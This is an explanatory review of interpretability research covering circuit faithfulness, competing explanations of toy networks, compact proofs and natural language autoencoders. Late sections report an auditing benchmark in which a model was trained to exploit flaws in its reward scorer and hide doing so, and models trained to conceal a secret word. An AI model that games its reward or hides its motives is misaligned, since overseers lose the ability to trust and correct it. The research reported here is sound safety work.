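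Sparse autoencoders do poorly by the standard that explanations should be hard to vary. Some of their features have little effect on the network's output, so a researcher can change them and the explanation remains almost as accurate. Researchers also add more features without a clear reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that using description length limits this growth, but that how to find features that are hard to vary and that the network uses remains an open question.

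Accuracy and simplicity alone can settle some choices between explanations. A third explanation that took 250 bits and was wrong in 5% of cases would be unnecessary, because the 200-bit explanation is both shorter and more accurate. New data can settle others. If the long explanation's error rate rose from 1% to 12% on new inputs while the short one's stayed at 10%, the short one would be both simpler and more accurate.

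But when the long explanation stays more accurate on new inputs, the virtues alone don't settle which explanation to prefer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that accuracy and simplicity can conflict, and suggest aiming for the Pareto frontier, the set of explanations that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in the other. The 20-bit and 200-bit explanations are both on it. Hard-to-varyness can't always decide between them either, because it may be impossible to improve either one by small changes. Comparing their scores does decide between them, but only once someone has chosen a measure of complexity and a number of cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field has not yet agreed on a measure of simplicity. They see promise in compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about a model's performance.

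Simplicity probably doesn't make an explanation of a network more likely to be true. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, whether or not people would find its method simple. If a language model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, as Belinkov reports, the simplest account of its arithmetic is probably false. A person may still prefer that account because it is easier to use, but ease of use isn't evidence that it is true.

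### Strength and faithfulness in GPT-2

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses different explanations for different inputs, because an average score can hide where an explanation fails.

Researchers trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the intermediate steps in each layer. Up to layer 4, the model stored the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had only the total. In the layers between, no single explanation was fully accurate. Of the explanations in which the model first adds two of the numbers, the most accurate was that it adds the first two, perhaps because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has not yet seen the third number when it processes the second.

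Pîslar and colleagues represented each possible state as a causal model, a small diagram of which values the network has computed and how it uses them. They then combined several models by dividing the inputs among them. In their example, the network starts by adding the first two numbers if the first number is 3 or less, and the last two if it is 4, 5 or 6. For anything higher, the explanation includes only the fact that the network produces the total. They call this last part the trivial model because it is always faithful but gives no intermediate steps.

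A hypothesis is stronger if it explains more inputs without using the trivial model:

strength = 1 − inputs given to the trivial model ÷ all inputs

In the illustration, the first number is above 6 in 400 of the 1,000 possible inputs, so the strength is 0.6. Faithfulness is the interchange intervention accuracy. To find the best division, Pîslar and colleagues set a minimum faithfulness and had a computer give each causal model as many inputs as it could without falling below it, starting with the inputs whose swaps worked most often. Repeating this for minimums of 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% gives a curve of strength against faithfulness.

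They also tried it on a logic task with 64 inputs, such as working out whether "not (not X and Y)" is true. When the required faithfulness was 80%, every causal model they tried covered all the inputs by itself. At 100%, single models covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. According to the second combination, for some inputs the layer still stores whether to reverse X, and for others it has already carried out every reversal that affects X. Combinations also covered more inputs than single models on the addition task when the required faithfulness was high, but not when it was 80%.

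The curve lets a researcher report what they can explain at each level of accuracy without treating one level as right for everyone. But strength counts only the inputs an explanation covers, not how much it reveals about them. "The first number is still stored separately" counts as much as "the network has added the first two numbers", though it describes less of the calculation.

Strength also doesn't measure how complicated the division of inputs is. "If the first number is 3 or less" is easy to remember, but the computer can choose any group of inputs, including one with no pattern. Saying which of three models applies to each of 64 inputs can take up to 101 bits. The minimum description length rule would count those bits.

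### The faithfulness required and the size of a circuit

Researchers often judge a circuit's simplicity by counting its connections, but the count depends on how faithful the circuit has to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 Small, both trained further on the same text. One version received adversarial training, which added small disturbances to the numbers that represent each word, chosen to do as much harm as possible. Both versions still completed over 99% of the sentences about Mary and John correctly.

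Elimadi ranked each model's 32,491 connections by importance and counted how many a circuit needed to reach a given faithfulness on these sentences:

| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the standard model seems simpler. At 95%, its circuit is eight times as large as the other model's and contains about half of all its connections, so it is hard to call it an explanation. A study that reported only one row of this table could find either model simpler, depending on the row.

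The results at 90% and 95% faithfulness are more reliable because they held for all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks, and for another pair trained on different text. The standard model's advantage at 70% reversed in that other pair, where the adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, because it reproduces too little of the behaviour. Circuits that tied may still differ in size, since Elimadi tested only certain sizes. The work covers one small model and one task on which both versions performed equally well.

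Having fewer features does not guarantee a smaller circuit. A sparse autoencoder reproduced the adversarially trained model's activations slightly better than the other model's and used 26% fewer features for it on the task. These results alone would have made the adversarially trained model look simpler throughout, but the two models' circuits were the same size at 85%.

How much simpler one circuit is than another also depends on whether we count connections or the bits needed to describe them. If the connections follow no pattern, specifying which 16,000 of the 32,491 belong to a circuit takes about 32,500 bits, and specifying which 2,000 takes about 10,800. The larger circuit has eight times as many connections, but its description is only three times as long.

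### Four definitions of a minimal circuit

Even at a fixed level of faithfulness, researchers can mean different things by a minimal circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four definitions and illustrate them with a network of six parts. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are 1:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
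| 1 | y |
| 2 and 3 | x |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if x and y differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output is always y. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs y for every input. The definitions lead to circuits of very different sizes:

| Definition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
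| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

The circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3 shows why testing one part at a time can mislead. Removing only part 2 or only part 3 breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves part 1, which gives the right output.

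Stricter definitions take more computation to satisfy. In a network with n parts, the number of tests needed to find a quasi-minimal circuit grows only with the logarithm of n, but finding a locally minimal one may take about n² tests. A common method goes through the parts once and removes each one the circuit doesn't need to stay faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't meet this condition, since adding a connection can move a circuit's output further from the full network's. Finding the smallest circuit by trying every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical as networks get larger.

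Hadad and colleagues also measured how much larger a circuit has to be when it must be proven to work. Using small image classifiers, they compared circuits tested on sample images with circuits that a computer had proved would stay close to the network for every small change to those images. For one classifier of everyday objects, the sampled circuits had 16.5 parts on average, but only 46.5% passed the stricter test. The proven circuits averaged 19.2 parts, and all of them passed. Fewer than three extra parts, on average, removed the failures, but finding each circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Current proof methods can't handle the largest models.

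The smallest circuit also may not be the best description of how the network works. In the six-part example, part 1 copies y, while parts 2 and 4 recover y from x and whether the two inputs differ. Both circuits always give the right answer, and the full network contains both. The first has fewer parts, but that is no reason to think the network relies on it more.

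## Choosing between rival explanations that fit equally well

Two explanations can fit a network equally well even when they describe the same neurons. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR, short for "exclusive or". Neuron 1 holds 4A + B, neuron 2 holds A + 4B, and the later layers compute the output from their sum:

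output = 1 − |neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 5| ÷ 5

| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

What each neuron seems to store depends on the cut-off above which we count its activation as high. Neuron 1 is high whenever A is 1 if the cut-off is 2.5, and whenever at least one input is 1 if the cut-off is 0.5. Neuron 2 is high whenever B is 1 if the cut-off is 2.5, and only when both inputs are 1 if the cut-off is 4.5.

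One explanation is that the neurons store A and B, and the later layers check whether they differ. Another is that neuron 1 stores "at least one input is 1" and neuron 2 stores "both inputs are 1", and the later layers check that the first is true and the second false. Both explanations give the right output for all four possible inputs, so no input can distinguish between them.

### How many explanations pass the usual tests

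Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit small networks trained on logic functions such as XOR. They tested two search strategies. "Where-then-what" finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then works out what its parts compute. "What-then-where" starts with an algorithm and looks for activations that implement it, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does.

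One study examined an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for a computer to check every circuit. The researchers ran each circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then searched for ways to divide each neuron's activations into 0 and 1 so that the neuron acted as a logic gate. The 85 circuits had about 536 such interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

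The test of the other strategy covered only two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, and the other checks for A without B or B without A. There were 159 ways to match these algorithms to groups of neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Each match only assigned ranges of activation to the values 0 and 1, so the result did not require the unlimited maps that can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

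These totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. Two circuits that differ by one connection count separately, as do two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses has far fewer explanations to choose from. But even then, at least two algorithms passed the test perfectly.

When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has made such a count for a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may be different for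 language models.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that people who only want to predict or control a network do not need a unique explanation, but that anyone who believes understanding requires a single correct account needs stricter tests than the usual ones. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra part is a good reason to reject an explanation that describes a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out, or judging it by several criteria together.

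It may also be impossible to narrow the explanations down to one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Anyone who only needs predictions can use either formulation, but the choice matters when rival explanations predict different results in a case nobody has tested.

### A dispute about group operations

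Researchers have had a dispute of this kind about small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, the six ways of rearranging three books on a shelf form a group. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as one of the six. One of the six leaves every book in place, and each rearrangement has one that undoes it. Bracketing a series of three rearrangements differently doesn't change the result. But the order can matter. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two books and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

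Most of the networks in the dispute learned the group of 120 ways to rearrange five items. Given two rearrangements, a network with one hidden layer had to output which of the 120 results from doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 pairs, so researchers can test every input, and the trained networks get essentially all of them right.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. They call such an assignment a representation. The simplest useful one for rearrangements is a single number, 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Two odd rearrangements combine into an even one, just as −1 times −1 is 1. Another representation uses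 4 × 4 matrices. On this account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices for the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them.
3. For each of the 120 candidate answers, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is the candidate's score.

For the 4 × 4 matrices, the score is the number of items that return to where they started, minus 1. Undoing the right answer returns all five items, which gives a score of 4. Undoing a wrong answer returns at most three, so its score is at most 2.

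Chughtai and colleagues found that the scores predicted by these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's output scores. The input weights consisted almost entirely of the same two representations. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the product of the 4 × 4 matrices made the network do worse than random guessing, even though that part accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the relevant neurons. Removing the parts that matched the separate inputs had no effect on performance.

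Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network but proposed that its neurons instead check whether the combined rearrangement belongs to certain sets called cosets. One coset contains every rearrangement that moves the item in place 5 to place 1.

A neuron can check this by adding two numbers that sum to 0 only if the places match. The first number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if the first rearrangement moves the item to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if the second rearrangement moves the item in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively, to place 1. For example, if the first rearrangement moves the item to place 2 and the second moves the item in place 2 to place 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second moves the item in place 5 to place 1 instead, the sum is −2 − 4 = −6.

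A ReLU also turns −6 into 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect this mismatch. If either neuron is active, the item did not go from place 5 to place 1. Together, the checks for all 25 combinations of starting and final place identify the rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five items and 100 on six. For the vast majority of neurons, each input's contribution was almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not follow the cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks. The researchers found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the single numbers 1 and −1.

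The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they predict similar outputs. In the coset account, a candidate's score reflects how many cosets it shares with the right answer. For cosets like the one above, this is the number of items that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place. The score in the matrix account is that number minus 1. The accounts disagree about whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices or checks membership of cosets.

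Stander and colleagues tried to decide between the explanations by intervening on the network. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value further reduced the network's already tiny prediction error. They considered the last result very strange and said that the matrix account does not predict it.

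### An account that combines the two

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated these interventions on networks that had learned clock arithmetic with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks. Yet every intervention changed the results in the same direction as before. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it at 99.7%, and taking the absolute value reduced the error. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for cosets, because networks that don't use cosets respond to them in similar ways.

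Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier accounts describe single neurons correctly but do not explain how the neurons work together. The matrix account does not explain how ReLUs carry out the multiplication. The coset account specifies when a neuron's total should be 0 but not how large it should be otherwise, although the network's answer depends on that size.

Their own account is easiest to picture with three books, each assigned to a corner of an equilateral triangle. Swapping two books corresponds to flipping the triangle, and moving every book along one place, with the last going to the front, corresponds to turning it. A 2 × 2 matrix can describe each flip or turn. With five items, the triangle becomes five points in four dimensions, all the same distance apart, and 4 × 4 matrices move the points.

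On this account, each neuron handles a pair of points, and the network needs neurons for all 25 pairs. An input's contribution to a neuron comes from a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The contribution also depends only on how the rearrangement moves one particular point, so it is the same for every rearrangement in a coset, as Stander and colleagues found.

The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The group of permutations of five items has two representations by 4 × 4 matrices, and networks learn one of them much more often, which the size of the matrices cannot explain. The common one moves a set of 5 points and needs 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

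### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A computer program takes a network and an explanation of it, and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. A record of the program's calculations is a mathematical proof, so a faster program gives a shorter proof.

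Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any explanation, but the proof is very long. Claiming only that accuracy is at least 0% needs almost no proof but is useless. A good explanation allows a short proof of high accuracy, because the proof can skip cases that the explanation shows to be alike. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method works for mechanistic explanations from any source.

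For the group networks, the program builds a simplified network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer's score is above the runner-up's in the simplified network, and how much that lead could shrink in the real one. If the lead is 3 and could shrink by at most 2, the real network must also give the right answer. If it could shrink by 4, the program can't guarantee anything for that input. The proven accuracy is the share of inputs with a guarantee.

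Gross and colleagues first tried the method on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers do this by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Proofs that used more of this explanation were much shorter but guaranteed less:

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
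| Treats the transformer's main parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also uses how those parts work | 70.2% | 2 million |

The figure falls to 70.2% because the explanation does not describe the transformers exactly and the program has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, not because the transformers make more mistakes.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on the five-item group:

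| Explanation | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (tries every input) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| Pairs of points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The account based on pairs of points saves time because it implies that the right answer leads by the same amount for every pair of inputs, so the program calculates that lead only once. Wu and colleagues report no separate figure for the matrix account, but say they could not prove a useful accuracy from the earlier explanations alone.

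The average of 50.4% is misleading, because the proven accuracy was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the networks and found that 45 did not fit their account. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The average for the other 55 was 91.7%.

A high proven accuracy is strong evidence that an explanation captures how a network gets its answers, but a low one is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of their proof for cosets. They could not turn the coset account into a guarantee, so its proven accuracy is 0%, but the neurons may still use cosets. All 100 networks had the properties that both earlier papers described, including those the new account does not fit. The new account therefore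 settles much of the dispute for about half of the networks and leaves the rest without a complete explanation.

Extending compact proofs to large models is difficult because small errors add up. Suppose an explanation is wrong by up to 0.1 about each of 100 neurons. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which would make the total 10. Later layers can magnify this further, until the proof guarantees nothing even though the network works well. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key challenge, and they tested only one-layer transformers.

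A proof also needs an exact definition of success. "Pick the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for a helpful or honest answer.

### Testing rivals where they disagree

Most researchers who have two good explanations of a large model will not be able to prove anything about it. They can still look for a case in which the explanations make different predictions:

1. Write down what each explanation predicts for the same inputs and interventions.
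2. Look for a case where the predictions differ, starting with new inputs because they don't put the network into an unnatural state.
3. Decide which results would favour each explanation, then run the test, preferably on several trained networks.
4. If no such case turns up, report both explanations and what they have in common.

For the XOR network at the start of this section, changing the inputs can't distinguish the two explanations, so a researcher needs an intervention. An obvious one is to copy neuron 1's activation from a run on A = 1, B = 0 into a run where both inputs are 0. The output should change to 1 whether neuron 1 stores A or "at least one input is 1". The network outputs 0.8, which is close to 1, so this test can't distinguish the explanations either.

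Copying neuron 1 from a run on A = 0, B = 1 is more useful. A is 0 in both runs, so the first explanation predicts that the output will stay at 0. The second predicts 1, because "at least one input is 1" becomes true while "both inputs are 1" stays false. The network outputs 0.2, which favours the first explanation but shows that it is not exact, because neuron 1 also carries a little information about B.

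The interventions on the group networks had the same weakness as the first swap. They confirmed the coset account's predictions, but nobody had shown that a different mechanism would give different results. Researchers can check whether a test separates rival explanations by repeating it on a network that cannot work in the proposed way, as Wu and colleagues did with clock arithmetic. A test can also count against both explanations, so researchers should allow for a third.

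When researchers cannot find a test that separates two explanations, what the explanations agree on can still be useful. At the end of 2023, for example, researchers could fairly have reported that a few representations account for almost all of the group networks' input weights, and that candidates score higher when they put more items in the right place. They would have had to leave open how the hidden layer produces those scores.

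## Explaining activations in plain English: a worked case

People have to work out what each feature of a sparse autoencoder means. A natural language autoencoder skips that step by describing an activation in English. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, after using it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Almost anyone can read these descriptions, but it is harder to tell whether they are accurate.

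### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool built from two altered copies of the model it explains. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the prediction is close, the text must have carried a lot of information about the activation.

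The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to write a description, with the activation inserted where a word's numbers would normally go. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from. The researchers scale every activation to a length of 1 and measure the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. If the original is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08.

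Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce this error. The verbaliser is trained with a form of reinforcement learning instead, because it outputs whole words, which can't change by tiny amounts. It generates several descriptions of an activation, and training makes it more likely to generate the ones that led to smaller errors.

An ordinary language model has never been trained to read an activation in place of a word, so at first the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about there in order to predict the next words. They then train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the model's thinking.

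In early experiments without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To keep it readable, the researchers also penalise the verbaliser for moving away from the writing style it learned in the warm start. Leaving out a rescaling of the error, the verbaliser's reward is:

reward = −reconstruction error − weight × penalty

The penalty compares the verbaliser's current probabilities for the next word with those it had after the warm start. Suppose it used to give "rabbit" and "hare" a probability of 50% each and now gives them 90% and 10%. The penalty is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or 0.53 bits.

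The reward does not require the verbaliser's descriptions to be true. The verbaliser could write "tax law" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about tax law. The reconstructor could learn the swap and recover both activations perfectly, and both descriptions would still be fluent English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the tool doesn't depend much on exact wording. But these tests wouldn't detect the swap between dogs and tax law, because a false description stays false when it is paraphrased, shuffled or translated.

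### Results on Claude

After the warm start, the tool typically explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a text-classification test for Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

To test whether a description captured something the model uses, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations should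 change the rhyme.

It did so about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. Some of the other lines made little sense. This is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the whole description was true. The description also included a quoted line about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the prompt.

The edit might also have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan. A further experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that didn't mention any particular answer. Opus was given a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user's request for an odd one, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction.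 However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think it shows only that the activation affects the choice. The activation could instead represent the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, and steering would have the same effect.

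The auditing benchmark tested whether the tool helps an AI auditor find the single motive behind a model's many odd habits. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. This produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it.

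That is a large improvement on a hard task, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool helped it connect the habits to their cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits it found. A tool trained on a later layer often mentioned individual habits but never the motive, so someone who examined only that layer could have wrongly concluded that there was no hidden motive.

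In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models trained to keep a secret word. They took the difference between each trained model's activations and the original model's, and had a verbaliser describe it. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. As with the audit, the researchers could check the answer because they had planted it.

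### How often the claims are true

Confabulation means presenting invented details as fact. To measure it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check each one against the input text. Claims about general themes, such as "this is about Korean historical records", were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named entities, such as people, and 24% for claims about details, such as exact quotations.

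Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, a description might name the wrong king from the right dynasty. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers give these more weight.

A false claim can improve the reconstruction if it is close to the truth. Suppose a text is about the Korean king Jungjong. The explanation "A text about Korean kings" might give an error of 0.30, and adding "Jungjong" might reduce the error to 0.20. Adding the name of a different king from the same dynasty instead might give an error of 0.26, so the verbaliser would get a higher reward for a false name than for no name.

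The researchers found a similar pattern when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction most, followed by related false claims and then unrelated false ones. This held only on average, so the reconstruction error is a poor test of any single claim. Because true claims help most, the researchers expected further training to reduce confabulation, but the confabulation rate stayed about the same.

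Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One AI judge saw only the description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten options. Another judge compared each claim with the text before that point:

| Model explained | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
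|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Guessing would pick the right continuation 10% of the time, so the descriptions are very informative even though the text doesn't support most of their claims. Some unsupported claims may be true because the text may not settle them, so the last column doesn't measure how many claims are false.

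Lek and colleagues trained the tool themselves on three open models. As the reconstructions improved, the descriptions became more useful but also contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on Claude, so the increase in unsupported claims may depend on the model or on how the judge counts them.

Lek and colleagues also point out that the usual reward can fail to credit true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the best single guess has the same average squared error as it would without a description, so the verbaliser earns no reward for it.

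The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description "horizontal" is enough to identify the right one, so it earns a reward. Compared with the usual method, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen and from 78% to 61% for Gemma, while the descriptions remained about as useful overall. But most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and Flow-NLA, like the usual method, doesn't reward truth directly.

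An informal post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, describes adding a reward for facts that match the input exactly. This can reduce the number of invented names, but it can't check a claim about the model's reasoning, because the input text doesn't contain the answer.

### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much the method depends on Claude's guesses. They used Anthropic's code to train natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Claude wrote its usual summaries for the normal version, and false statements related to the text for another. For example, when the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

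The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the input text. The word has a different meaning here from its usual one in interpretability, because a convincing claim about the wrong subject would not count. A plausible claim in this sense may also be false about what the model is computing. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 new texts and gave partial credit for partly true ones:

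| Starting descriptions | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, although the normal one made more than ten times as many plausible claims. No one could have told from the variance explained alone that one version had started from false descriptions.

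Training did remove text that carried no information. In another version, every starting summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, probably because it was the same for every activation and used up limited space. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training would not remove it for the same reason.

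The researchers offer two possible explanations for the high score of the version with a false start, and both could be true. First, a little true information may be enough. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and a version trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal summaries, which covers that word, reached 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If descriptions of texts about dogs usually mention cats, the reconstructor can learn that "cats" means dogs.

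The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Even the normal version made far fewer true claims than Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6, although that tool explained less of the variance (0.61). The false start might therefore have a weaker or stronger effect in a larger model. Lek and colleagues did not repeat the false start, but their results support the finding that claims can become less reliable as normal training continues.

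### The dispute over opaque tools

Critics object that the verbaliser is a language model as complicated as the one it explains. The verbaliser can use information from its own training to describe things that the activation doesn't contain, whereas a probe only adds up weighted activations and so has little capacity to add anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the tool is a black box and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular claim.

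Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar tool, whose results show that a description can identify an activation without being the best source of information about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

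A tool's complexity is a reason for caution mainly when nobody can check its results many times against known answers. Once people have made those checks, they have good reason to trust even a complicated tool. Some critics conclude instead that people should trust a tool less the more complicated it is, but simple tools can mislead too. Reading the ten sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT is completely transparent, yet it produced labels that failed on other datasets.

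Anthropic's researchers defend the tool as a way to generate hypotheses that they then check by other means. Their best example concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to a user writing in English. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker before the prompt contained any obvious clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. These examples supported the hypothesis regardless of how the researchers had arrived at it.

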